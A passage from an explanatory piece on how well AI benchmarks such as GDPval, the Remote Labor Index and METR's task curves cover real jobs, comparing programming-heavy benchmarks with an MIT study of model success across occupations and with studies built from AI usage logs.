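| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also concentrate on two activities, getting information and working with computers, and rarely test interaction with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute this to builders' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check. GDPval had the best overall coverage of the 43 benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index appears to cover much less, but the researchers could analyse only nine of its projects because most are private.

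The MIT results give only limited support to the idea that the emphasis on programming makes AI look better than it is across the economy. Models succeeded on 55.6% of text tasks in computing and mathematics, slightly below the overall average and almost the same as the 56.0% in management. But those models only wrote text, while an agent can run its code and correct the errors, so it may have an advantage in programming that would not appear in the MIT results.

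The emphasis on programming could more seriously distort estimates of how well AI performs on long tasks. Wang and colleagues found that agents' success in software engineering drops sharply as the number of steps in a task grows, consistent with METR's steeper curve. If office work follows the flatter MIT curve, programming benchmarks will exaggerate AI's difficulty with long tasks in other fields.

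Mertens and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Appel and colleagues and by Tomlinson and colleagues, that started from records of AI use and matched people's conversations with AI to O\*NET tasks. These studies describe what people use AI for, while the MIT study measures whether workers would accept the result. Records of use will contain too few of the tasks that AI does badly, that employers forbid people to use AI for, or that nobody has thought to try with AI. Testing models on a random sample of logged requests would give a success rate for current use, but estimating what AI could do in the rest of the economy would still require tasks from people's jobs.
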